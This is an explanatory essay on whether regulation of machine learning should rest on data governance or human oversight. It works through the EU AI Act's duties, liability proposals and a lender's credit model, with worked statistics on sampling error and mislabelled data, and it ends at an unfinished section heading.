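# Data governance or human oversight: which should the regulation of machine learning rely on?

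## The two duties and where each applies in a machine learning system

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks, employers and public agencies use it to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare benefit. Lawmakers can try to prevent bad decisions by regulating at two points. Data governance duties apply when a system is made, and cover how its makers choose, collect, label, check and record the data they use to build and test it. Human oversight duties apply while the system runs, and require supervision by people who can understand, question, override or stop it.

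The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes both duties. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes how the Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to systems of minimal or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices and are subject to the Act's strictest duties. They include software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

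Since high-risk systems come under both duties, the dispute is about how to divide limited attention, money and enforcement between them. A company that pays staff to correct its records has less to spend on reviewers with enough time to read each file. A regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between examining datasets and watching how employees handle a system's recommendations. Some scholars hold that regulators have come to rely too much on human oversight and should rely more on data governance.

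### A lender's model, stage by stage

Suppose a lender uses a model that recommends granting or refusing each loan application, and one of its loan officers sees the recommendation. The AI Act splits responsibility for such a system between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A lender that builds its own model is both. If it buys the model from a software company, the two duties can fall on different organisations, because the software company is the provider and does most of the work on data, while the lender's employees supervise the result.

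Eight stages lie between the lender's first plans and its routine use of the model, and the duties reach them unevenly:

| Stage | Data governance | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to predict | Covers the design choice | Nothing is running yet |
| Collecting data | Applies in full | Nothing is running yet |
| Labelling | Applies in full | Nothing is running yet |
| Training | Covers training and validation data | Provider builds in the means of supervision |
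| Testing | Covers test data | Provider can try out those means |
| Deployment | Deployer answers for input data it controls | Deployer appoints and prepares overseers |
| Individual decisions | Reaches only the data going in | Applies in full |
| Monitoring | Covers data that have gone out of date | Applies in full |

The lender wants to know who will be a good customer, but no database records that, so it has to use something it can count, such as whether a borrower misses three payments in the first two years. If it had chosen the profit on each loan instead, the model would favour different people, since a borrower who often pays late may bring in a good deal in fees. Data governance covers this early choice too. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting a standard on datasets, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists design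 choices within the standard's scope, along with collection and preparation.

Next the lender gathers its past applications, including applicants' incomes, debts and payment histories. The draft standard defines ways to measure whether such a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. If the lender has so far lent only in cities, farmers with seasonal incomes will hardly appear in its files, and the model will have little basis for judging them.

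Each past loan also needs a label, the recorded answer that the model will learn to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. Labels and data are meant to record the ground truth, the real state of affairs, but they can be wrong. A clerk's occasional random mistakes do limited damage, because they partly cancel out over thousands of loans. A systematic error skews the records in one direction for some people or cases. Suppose one branch recorded every late payment by immigrants but ignored those by other customers. A model trained on those labels will rate immigrants as worse risks, and ten times as many records from that branch won't correct this. Applicants whom the lender refused have no label, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. According to Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, slides by the convenor of the responsible working group, the June 2025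 version of the draft standard had separate chapters for raw data and for annotations, the labels and notes that people add. Both chapters dealt with bias and with entries planted to corrupt the model.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The lender sets aside some loans as validation data, to compare versions of the model, and others as test data, for a final check. Article 10 of the AI Act, the provision on data quality, covers the training, validation and test data. Under the article as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system that involves no training, such as one that runs on handwritten rules, has to meet the quality criteria only for its test data. Human oversight also first becomes relevant at this stage, because the provider decides what the loan officer will see on the screen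 and whether there is a way to stop the system. The Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively.

In testing, the lender runs the finished model on loans that were not used in training. The test loans also have to be independent of the training loans. If a couple took out two loans, and one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model's score will overstate how well it performs. Davenport's outline lists the independence of test data as a separate topic. Independence does not correct errors in the labels, however. When the test labels come from the branch that logged immigrants' late payments more strictly, a model can pass the test by repeating the branch's error.

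Once the model is deployed and receives live applications, the lender must put people in charge of it who have the competence, training and authority for the job. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act weakened a broader duty, in Article 4, to train staff who work with any AI system. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they need only take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

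The lender then uses the model in individual decisions. The model recommends refusing an applicant who missed four payments last spring, and the loan officer either accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The officer might learn from a phone call that the applicant was in hospital at the time. No duty about training data could have supplied that fact, because it isn't in the lender's records.

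Monitoring involves both duties. The lender compares the model's predictions with borrowers' actual repayments, which takes time because a loan can run for years before it fails. Meanwhile, interest rates may rise or a large local employer may close, after which data that were accurate when collected no longer describe current conditions. Engineers call this drift. A person has to notice it, and the remedy is usually new data. But the model's decisions have also shaped the new data, because the people it led the lender to refuse have again left no record of repayment.

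### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

Writers in law and computer science often describe the human role as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop." Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that people use these phrases too loosely. "In the loop" can describe both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test for systems in operation. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system decides by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result.

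A loan officer is in the loop if every refusal waits for the officer's signature, and on the loop if refusals go out after an hour unless the officer vetoes them. The two arrangements may look almost the same on the screen, but when the officer goes to lunch, applications pile up under the signature rule and refusals go out unread under the veto rule.

The level of human oversight can vary within one system. A lender might let the model grant small loans automatically but send every refusal to an officer. It then has a human in the loop for refusals and, at most, a human on the loop for small loans.

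Timing also matters for people on the loop. An officer who watches decisions live can stop a particular refusal. An auditor who reads the log every Friday is too late to help that week's applicants, but the audit may lead the lender to change the model's settings for later ones. A manager can also set limits beforehand, such as a ceiling on the loans that the model may grant alone, and revise them based on results. Baum and Laux count all of this as on-the-loop involvement, but only live monitoring can change the outcome for the current applicant. They add that AI agents may act too fast for people to correct them live or afterwards, which leaves limits set in advance as the workable option.

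Being in the loop or on the loop doesn't amount to oversight. A loan officer who signs two hundred refusals an hour is in the loop, because nothing goes out without the signature, but supervises nothing. Baum and Laux describe human oversight in the legal sense as a demanding form of on-the-loop involvement, in which the overseer must be prepared to step in and able to do so effectively. They place Article 14 of the AI Act, its oversight provision, in this category, and contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which many lawyers read as calling for a human in the loop. In practice, a single loan officer may have to both take part in the decision and check the system that informs it. Baum and Laux treat this double role as a problem for workplace designers to solve through the system's architecture and the information people get.

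A check is also more useful when the checker's judgement is independent. An officer who reads the file before seeing the model's recommendation has separate grounds for disagreeing with it, while one who knows the applicant only through the model's score and list of risk factors does not, even if both have the same power to override it. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. For example, an officer might confirm a refusal even though a letter in the file shows that the applicant has paid off the debt in question, or overlook an obviously forged payslip because the model raised no warning.

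### When the duties take effect, and the missing standards

The lender doesn't yet have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. They were due to apply to credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices, it moved the date back a year, to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

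In the regulation's recitals, the EU's lawmakers say they delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. They say that keeping the old date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

Some systems will stay exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules will cover a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system qualifies for this exemption if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no such final date. A private lender that puts its model into service in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could go on using it without meeting the Act's data governance or human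 oversight duties. This large exception for credit models already in use weakens both duties equally.

The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical specifications. Providers don't have to use one, but those that do are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, provided its reference has been published in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Some of the difficulty lies in the legal wording. Davenport asks in the slides how anyone is to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

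In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on a shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Drafts still go out for public comment, but if the response is positive, the bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, though a first edition may come out with known objections unanswered. They call the measure exceptional and temporary.

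The AI Act has one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning the procedures a company uses to control and document its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. The dedicated standards on datasets, bias and human oversight were all still in development in October 2026, so providers can't yet rely on a harmonised standard made for either duty.

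Outside the harmonised standards, more guidance is available on data than on oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists a published international series on data quality for machine learning and a European technical report on data governance. The corresponding international guidance on human oversight was still in preparation. The European draft on oversight has reached public comment, which ran in Germany until 7 October 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to the British standards body's page on the same draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A lender that buys its model from a software company is not the main audience, although its loan officers will oversee the model.

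## The argument for regulating data instead of relying on human oversight

While the EU institutions were still negotiating the final text of the AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) argued in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that the draft relied too heavily on human oversight. They trace the problem to product safety law, from which the Act takes its method. Officials who regulate toasters can list the ways a toaster injures people and require a precaution against each, but the authors think machine learning has too many uses for this to work. They want regulators to start from a system's inputs, above all its data, because these have a strong influence on its results.

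They also criticize the Act's data rules. The Commission's draft required datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, which they call unrealistic and incompatible with the statistics behind machine learning. (The adopted Act softened the wording.) Developers often can't get the data they need, because publishers keep articles behind paywalls and privacy and copyright law restrict access to other material. New subjects have no past records to learn from, and people who profit from a particular result may plant misleading data. Retraining can correct some of this, but a company may decide not to pay for it if an outdated model hurts only a few of its customers. They warn that a rule demanding perfect data could discourage companies from investing in AI.

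### Four objections to human oversight

Many systems produce too many results for people to check each one, so overseers have to work from samples. Even a representative sample may not contain a rare harm. Suppose a lender's model makes one disastrous mistake in every 10,000 decisions. An auditor who draws 300 decisions at random has about a 3% chance of seeing such a mistake, and would have to read about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance.

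This assumes the auditor picks files at random. In practice, applicants complain, and an auditor can start with files that look unusual. A small lender with forty applications a day can have an officer read them all. The same arithmetic applies to data governance, since a test set of 300 loans would almost certainly miss the mistake too. Developers can add rare cases to a test set, but only if they know which cases to look for.

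People are also slow. An overseer may notice a harmful result too late to prevent the damage, so the paper concludes that oversight helps only with problems that recur systematically, and only if someone detects the pattern. This is true of systems that act immediately, such as the software steering a car, but a loan refusal can wait a day for a signature. However, a lender that makes every refusal wait needs enough officers to review them all, which is the same problem of numbers.

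The paper's concern about distress comes mainly from content moderation, where reviewers can suffer lasting psychological harm from what they have to look at. The risk depends on the material, and a loan officer reading payslips does not face it. Regulating data instead would not remove the risk, because somebody has to label violent images before a model can learn to recognise them. The paper adds that overseeing an algorithm is at best not very interesting, and loan officers might well agree.

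Their remaining objection is that people may be unable to judge whether an algorithm works as intended, especially when it is more accurate than they are. Oversight may work well enough only if experts in the subject do it, but such experts are scarce, and doctors who monitor a model have less time to treat patients. If people can't judge the algorithm, giving them more time and fewer cases won't make oversight effective.

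The evidence cited for this objection is thin. One study concerns the rules of thumb people use to recognise AI-written text, and another reports that GPT-4 passed the bar exam. Neither measured whether a supervisor catches a system's mistakes, which experiments on automation bias test more directly. The objection also assumes that an overseer has to be better than the system overall. A loan officer who learns that an applicant was in hospital can correct the model's refusal, even if the model is far better at ranking ten thousand borrowers.

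Regulators also have difficulty finding out whether oversight works at all. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires the overseer to be able to override the system. A regulator can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers such procedures a poor guide to whether that person could step in. A dataset is easier to inspect because it remains available and a second inspector can repeat the check. Even so, Kretschmer and colleagues note that nobody can identify errors in data without some knowledge of the ground truth.

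### Liability as the remedy

Kretschmer and colleagues go further than moving inspectors from oversight to datasets. They suggest replacing the Act's high-risk rules with liability, which determines who must correct the problem, and possibly pay, after a system has broken the law. Some uses could still be banned outright. For systems that keep changing in use, developers and deployers would share a duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and developers could not use contracts to pass this duty to their customers.

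A company can't retrain a model to remove an unlawful bias unless it knows what data went in and how those data led to the result. If it expects to have to make such a correction, it has a reason to keep records and check its data beforehand. The authors would also let developers escape liability only if they disclosed their inputs sufficiently. They accept that nobody can retrain a large model after every complaint, and expect developers and deployers to work out faster fixes together.

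To decide who should be liable, they ask where a data problem came from and whether the system keeps changing after deployment. They call a problem exogenous if it arises independently of what the provider and the users do, as when the world changes or a privacy law blocks access to data. An endogenous problem comes from behaviour inside the system's market, usually an attempt to game it. The combinations make a matrix with four cells, which the authors illustrate with a licence-plate reader at a car park and a chatbot:

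| Source of the data problem | Deployed once | Continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer is liable (a country redesigns its licence plates) | Developer is liable (the training text contains little of some languages) |
| Endogenous | Deployer is liable (a driver gets in with a fake plate) | Both are liable (someone feeds the chatbot biased data) |

Licence plates look the same for years, so the developer of a licence plate reader can train it once and must supply an update only when a country changes the design. Fake plates are the responsibility of the car park's operator. The chatbot learns from its users, so both the company that built the language model and the company that runs the chat service can affect what it learns. Under the proposal, the two companies would therefore share liability for manipulated data. For open-source models, liability would fall first on the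 deployer who adapts the model for a particular purpose.

They don't want developers to bear all the liability. Large firms can bear legal risk more easily than small ones, and heavy liability could push developers toward uses where someone else bears the risk.

The matrix works less well for some of the data problems that matter in lending. Under it, the developer is liable if interest rates rise and a one-off credit model goes out of date, and the lender is liable if applicants discover that splitting a debt into two smaller ones improves their score. But neither rule covers the branch that kept stricter records on immigrants, because its record-keeping was neither independent of the lender nor an attempt to game the model. If the lender gave those records to a software company to train a model, the matrix doesn't clearly assign liability. Yet the paper singles out systematic errors as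 crucial to avoid in credit scoring.

In the University of Lausanne's summary of the research, Christian Peukert, one of the four authors, says that inputs are easier to understand and control before deployment. That would also be a good reason to inspect data in advance, whereas liability begins with a breach. Liability improves data beforehand only if companies expect claims to succeed. To succeed, a rejected borrower would have to suspect the model, get evidence about it and have a loss that the law recognises.

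### What became of AI liability in the EU

When the four authors wrote, the Commission had proposed two liability laws, but only one was adopted. The other, the AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have helped people who sue under national rules based on fault. *AI liability directive*, a European Parliament page on the proposal's history, describes its two main tools. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. They could also have presumed a causal link, leaving the company to disprove it.

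In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. A notice in the Official Journal made the withdrawal official on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

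The Commission has not proposed a successor, but calls for liability rules have resumed. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links them to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before any customer was using the product. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Parts of that rulebook, including the high-risk duties, don't apply yet.

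The surviving law is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

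Under the directive, software is a product, and according to its recitals, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

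This gives companies some of the incentive that Kretschmer and colleagues wanted. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that a company has, so it doesn't itself force anyone to keep training records, but a company without records will find it hard to rebut a presumption. Manufacturers are also liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the product remains within their control. If a country redesigns its number plates and a car park barrier comes down on a car because it can't read the new ones, the maker of the software may have to pay, which is close to what the matrix recommends.

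The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can blame a human overseer. The manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage, so the maker of a faulty diagnostic system can't reduce a patient's compensation by arguing that a nurse should have overridden it. A court may, however, reduce the compensation of people who were themselves at fault, which could include a driver injured while failing to supervise a self-driving car.

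All this is of little use to the lender's customers. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the text prepared for adoption, compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed private data. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not trigger liability on their own. An applicant whom a biased model refuses a loan has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. Even a successful claim under the directive brings only money, not an order to retrain the model. In lending and hiring, then, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties without having the liability regime that the four authors wanted instead of those duties.

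### People in training and design

Coglianese and Crum (2024) also doubt late human intervention, but in *Taking Training Seriously* they propose involving people earlier, by having experts guide the training of high-stakes systems. Ordinary training rewards a model only for accurate answers, so a model that looks for cancer in medical scans may learn to rely on something irrelevant that happens to accompany the disease, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of the image.

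Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, describe several ways to prevent this, using examples from research on images. Developers can alter the training data, for instance by blurring the areas that human annotators consider unimportant. They can redesign the model so that its internal attention resembles that of people, though such changes often suit only one type of model. Or they can change the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, by adding a penalty:

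total loss = classification loss + human-guidance loss

The classification loss is high when the model gives wrong answers, and the human-guidance loss is high when the model relies on parts of the image other than those an expert marked as important. A model that detects cancer from the hospital's mark on the image will have a low classification loss but a high human-guidance loss. Further training will push it to rely on the areas the expert marked.

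Studies that Coglianese and Crum cite found that guided models were easier to interpret and performed better on new cases. But guiding a model takes extra work, because experts have to provide information about individual training examples, by marking images or letting researchers track their eye movements. Companies may skimp on this work or end up with too few examples. The model will also pick up a radiologist's errors, and it may then be hard to tell whether a mistake came from the expert or the machine. Once a model is better than the experts, their guidance may even limit its performance.

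Unlike Kretschmer and colleagues, the two authors see a clear need for human oversight after a system's launch. They also want regulators to pay more attention to training, which they call arguably the only time when people can influence how a model teaches itself. They find support for this in a draft of Article 14, which said that providers should build oversight into a system where technically feasible. That reading is generous, because the phrase fits a stop button or an on-screen warning more naturally than a radiologist marking training images.

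In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the American law professor Tschider (2024) is more sceptical of supervision. She uses "human in the loop" broadly enough to include people who only monitor a system, and argues that such people can't reliably make up for a bad design. The developers chose the data and ran the tests, so if they don't know all the ways their product can fail, it is dangerous to assume that a user will. A user's presence may also hide the problem, because companies would probably have to design better systems if they knew nobody would be there to step in.

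Human oversight can protect companies in court. Under US law, a company whose product injures someone may be able to blame the person who was supposed to be watching it. Contracts can also shift responsibility to customers, who then supervise software they don't understand.

Tschider proposes a statute with a presumption against humans in the loop. Developers would have to design each system to be safe without human supervision. They could rely on a human only after showing that they had designed the system thoroughly for that person's use, including ways to recognise dangerous malfunctions. The statute would set standards for selecting data and developing models, and require companies to keep design documents, including those for rejected designs, for at least ten years after release. People harmed by a breach of the statute could sue, and could prove that a design was defective more easily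 than they can now.

The European proposal by Kretschmer and colleagues would largely replace advance rules with liability. Tschider wants both, because compensation arrives only after someone has been hurt. Tschider's idea of design also covers much more than data. If software controls the locks on a river, accurate training data won't prevent a flood when a ransomware attack stops the locks from releasing water.

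### Whether the two duties are complements

All of these proposals face the objection that data governance and human oversight depend on each other. Data governance still relies on the judgement of people, such as the clerks who enter payments and the radiologists who mark scans, and they can be as tired or prejudiced as any overseer. Their mistakes may also affect more people. A loan officer who wrongly confirms a refusal harms one applicant, while a clerk who consistently mislabels a group's repayments can harm everyone in that group who applies later.

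Overseers need to know about the data. An officer who sees only a score of 41 out of 100 has little reason to question it. If the lender has documented that the training data contained hardly any farmers with seasonal incomes, the officer knows to read a farmer's file more carefully. Without that record, the officer would have to discover the weakness from a series of bad refusals.

Human oversight can also show where the data needs work. Suppose officers override sixty refusals in three months and forty of them concern farmers. The lender has learned where its dataset is weak. It also eventually finds out whether those farmers repay loans that the model would have refused, which gives it labels it could not get by checking old files. Tschider similarly argues that user feedback can reveal basic flaws in a design. Kretschmer and colleagues concede that people can help with systematic problems,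 and systematic errors are the ones that new data can correct.

Overrides can be poor training data, though, because they record an officer's disagreement with the model, and the officer may have been wrong. If officers make exceptions mostly for people who remind them of themselves, a model trained to imitate their overrides will learn to do the same. Waiting to train on actual repayments avoids copying the officers' opinions, but the repayment data will still cover only the people the officers chose to favour.

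The objection shows that a law with only one of the duties would make that duty harder to fulfil, but not how to divide a budget between them. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year and officers catch 20 of these errors, leaving 80 people without a loan they should have had. Better data that halved the model's errors would reduce this number to 40. Better oversight that doubled the share caught, from 20% to 40%, would reduce it only to 60. If both improvements cost the same, the lender should spend the money on data.

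Now suppose the officers already catch 80 of the 100 errors. Only 20 people are still wrongly refused, and halving the model's errors helps just 10 of them. In this respect the two duties are substitutes, because the better one works, the less the other can add. They may also interfere with each other. Bauer argues that people's ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good. If better data made the officers in the first example so trusting that they caught only 10% of errors, 45 people would still be wrongly refused. That is worse than 40 but better than the 60 who would be wrongly refused under improved oversight alone.

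The case for giving priority to data therefore depends heavily on how many errors overseers catch, and Kretschmer and colleagues have little evidence on this. Their liability proposal doesn't show that data should come first either, since a company that only wants to avoid claims could hire more reviewers if that cost less than improving its data. Tschider's presumption deals with the uncertainty by making the company prove that its overseers can do the job. A lender could start by slipping files with known errors into its officers' daily work and counting how many they catch.

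## What a legal duty of data quality requires

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out tasks on their training, validation and test data, and sets standards that the finished datasets must meet. The tasks roughly follow the order in which developers work.

A lender that builds its own credit model begins with design choices, such as whether three missed payments make someone a defaulter. It then has to account for how it collected its data and where they came from, including, for personal data, why they were first collected. That is easy for the lender's own payment records but harder for records bought from a phone company, whose customers gave their details to get a phone, not to have their credit scored.

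Preparing the data includes labelling, cleaning and updating them. Cleaning can itself damage the data. If the lender deletes every application that lacks a monthly income, it may remove most of the applications from farmers with seasonal earnings.

The lender must also state its assumptions, particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" (wording reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal). One assumption might be that people who miss three payments can't manage their debts. Once the lender has written this down, a reviewer can object that some of them were in hospital. The lender must then assess whether it has enough suitable data for the job.

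The remaining tasks concern bias and gaps in the data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online text of the provision as amended, providers must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must pay special attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when a lending model rejects applicants and so leaves no record of whether they would have repaid. They must take appropriate measures against the biases they find, identify any data gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them.

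A lender with hardly any farmers in its files can either collect more farmers' records or declare that the model is not meant for farmers. The second option exists because the standard Article 10 sets for datasets depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the article's fourth paragraph, quoted in Davenport's slides, it also depends on the setting in which people will use the system. Narrowing the purpose is cheaper, but farmers then need another way to get a loan.

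### How the wording softened

The Commission's 2021 draft required data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that Kretschmer and colleagues called unrealistic. The European Parliament's later amendments would have required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors", as quoted in *Preparing for the EU AI Act* by the law firm Baker Botts. A lender could have met that duty by checking its data properly for errors, even if it missed some.

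The adopted text falls between the two. Datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also, "to the best extent possible", be free of errors and complete enough for the system's purpose. This still sets a standard for the data, not only for the search, but it allows for what a provider can achieve. Recital 67, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same standards to labels. A lender could, in principle, check every label against bank statements, but "best extent possible" doesn't mention cost, so it leaves open how much a provider must spend.

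### The standards in statistical terms

The Act doesn't define these words, and the harmonised standard that should make them measurable is late. Statistics offers a reading of each.

An input is relevant to a model if it improves predictions of the outcome, given everything else the model already uses. A loan applicant's debts meet this test. Privacy law is stricter. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often judge relevance by predictive value, whereas the GDPR asks whether the data are necessary for the purpose. A lender might find that the hour at which people shop predicts default and still have no right to collect that information.

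Data are representative if they have the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. If a tenth of future loan applicants belong to an ethnic minority, about a tenth of the records should come from that minority, and the minority applicants in the records should resemble those who will apply. A random sample of all applicants would achieve this on average. A lender's past loans are not a random sample of applicants because they cover only the people it accepted.

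Completeness can mean that no record has blank fields or that no kind of person is missing from the data. Engineers usually mean the first, and Wang and colleagues read the AI Act as covering both. Blank fields do little harm if they occur at random. But if people with irregular earnings, such as farmers, tend to leave the income box empty, the remaining data will make incomes look steadier than they are. Filling the blanks with the average income would complete the table but put wrong incomes in the farmers' records. Completeness can also conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should hold no more personal data than they need.

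Data are free of errors if every recorded value matches the true value. Since no dataset achieves this, it matters whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors in a quantity, such as income, average out over many records, but if one branch always leaves out cash earnings, the average stays too low.

Random errors in yes-or-no labels don't cancel out completely. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and a clerk enters the wrong label for 1% of borrowers at random. Because far more people repay than default, the clerk mislabels more repayments as defaults (0.9% of all borrowers) than defaults as repayments (0.1%), and the measured default rate rises to 10.8%. But if the errors are equally common in every group, they hardly affect comparisons between groups.

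### Sampling error and mislabelling in the lender's files

Suppose the lender has 10,000 records, 9,000 from the majority and 1,000 from the minority, which matches their shares of the population. In both groups, 10% of borrowers really default. The lender doesn't know this and estimates each rate from its records. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is

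standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate and n the number of records. For the majority it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 9,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. For the minority it is about 0.95 points. The majority estimate will usually fall between 9.4% and 10.6%, and the minority estimate between 8.1% and 11.9%.

Even with a perfectly representative sample, then, the lender's estimate for the minority is three times less precise than its estimate for the majority. Precision depends on the number of records from a group, not on the group's share of the sample. If the lender collected 5,000 records from each group instead, both standard errors would be about 0.4 points. That sample would no longer mirror the population, but it would serve the minority better, and the lender could correct for the altered shares when calculating overall figures. Estimates for small subgroups are much less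 precise. With only 20 minority farmers in the files, the standard error for them is 6.7 points, which makes the estimate close to useless. The phrase "sufficiently representative" makes most sense as a demand for enough records from each group that matters.

More records solve this problem, but they don't solve mislabelling. Suppose a branch with a stricter rule for minority customers wrongly recorded 20% of their repayments as defaults. The 10% who really defaulted are still in the data, and the branch has added a fifth of the remaining 90%:

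measured rate = 10% + 20% × 90% = 28%

| Minority records | Standard error, correct labels | Expected rate, wrong labels | Standard error, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 28% | 1.42 points |
| 10,000 | 0.30 points | 28% | 0.45 points |
| 100,000 | 0.09 points | 28% | 0.14 points |

More data makes the lender more certain of the wrong figure. The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its systematic error plus its variance, which is the square of its standard error. At 1,000 records, the squared systematic error is 18² = 324 and the variance is about 2, so even unlimited records from the same branch would reduce the average squared error by less than 1%.

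An overall quality score would hardly reveal this. The branch mislabelled 180 loans, which leaves 98.2% of the lender's 10,000 labels correct. An auditor who checked 50 files at random would have about a 40% chance of finding no wrong labels. But of the 280 minority borrowers whom the files list as defaulters, 180 repaid. An auditor who drew 50 files from that group would find about 32 errors.

The auditor still needs the ground truth, for instance from bank statements, because the gap between 28% and 10% doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. The minority might really default more often. If the audit shows that the branch recorded a fifth of the repayments as defaults, the lender can calculate the true default rate as (28 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 10%. This corrects the average but not the individual labels that a model trains on.

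### Why checking for bias needs sensitive data

To draw files from the minority, the auditor has to know who belongs to it. The GDPR generally forbids organisations to use data on ethnicity, health, religion and a few other subjects, known as special categories. A law that requires lenders to look for ethnic bias therefore conflicts with this ban.

Leaving ethnicity out of a model doesn't remove the need to check for bias. Van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that other facts can act as proxies for ethnicity, such as a postcode in a segregated city. In the paper's fictional example, based on a real audit in the Netherlands, an agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents and uses a system to look for fraud. The system uses only a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. To find out whether these neutral-looking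 facts are proxies for ethnicity, the agency has to obtain data on students' ethnicity and test whether the facts predict it. Testing each fact alone is not enough, because several together can predict ethnicity even when none does so individually.

Public statistics on the ethnic make-up of each postcode would probably not help either, because grant recipients differ from the general population. In the real case, the auditors lacked sensitive data and tested for bias against groups outside the protected categories. Van Bekkum accepts that such a test may sometimes be enough, for example to see whether migrants in general do worse, but not enough to detect bias against a particular ethnic group.

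The conflict affects only part of discrimination law. EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds, and four of them are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not, so the lender can compare men with women without needing an exception.

People can give explicit consent to the use of their sensitive data, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often can't obtain valid consent. A loan applicant may feel unable to refuse. Applicants who agree may also differ from those who don't, in which case the lender would be checking for bias with an unrepresentative sample.

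### Article 4a and its conditions

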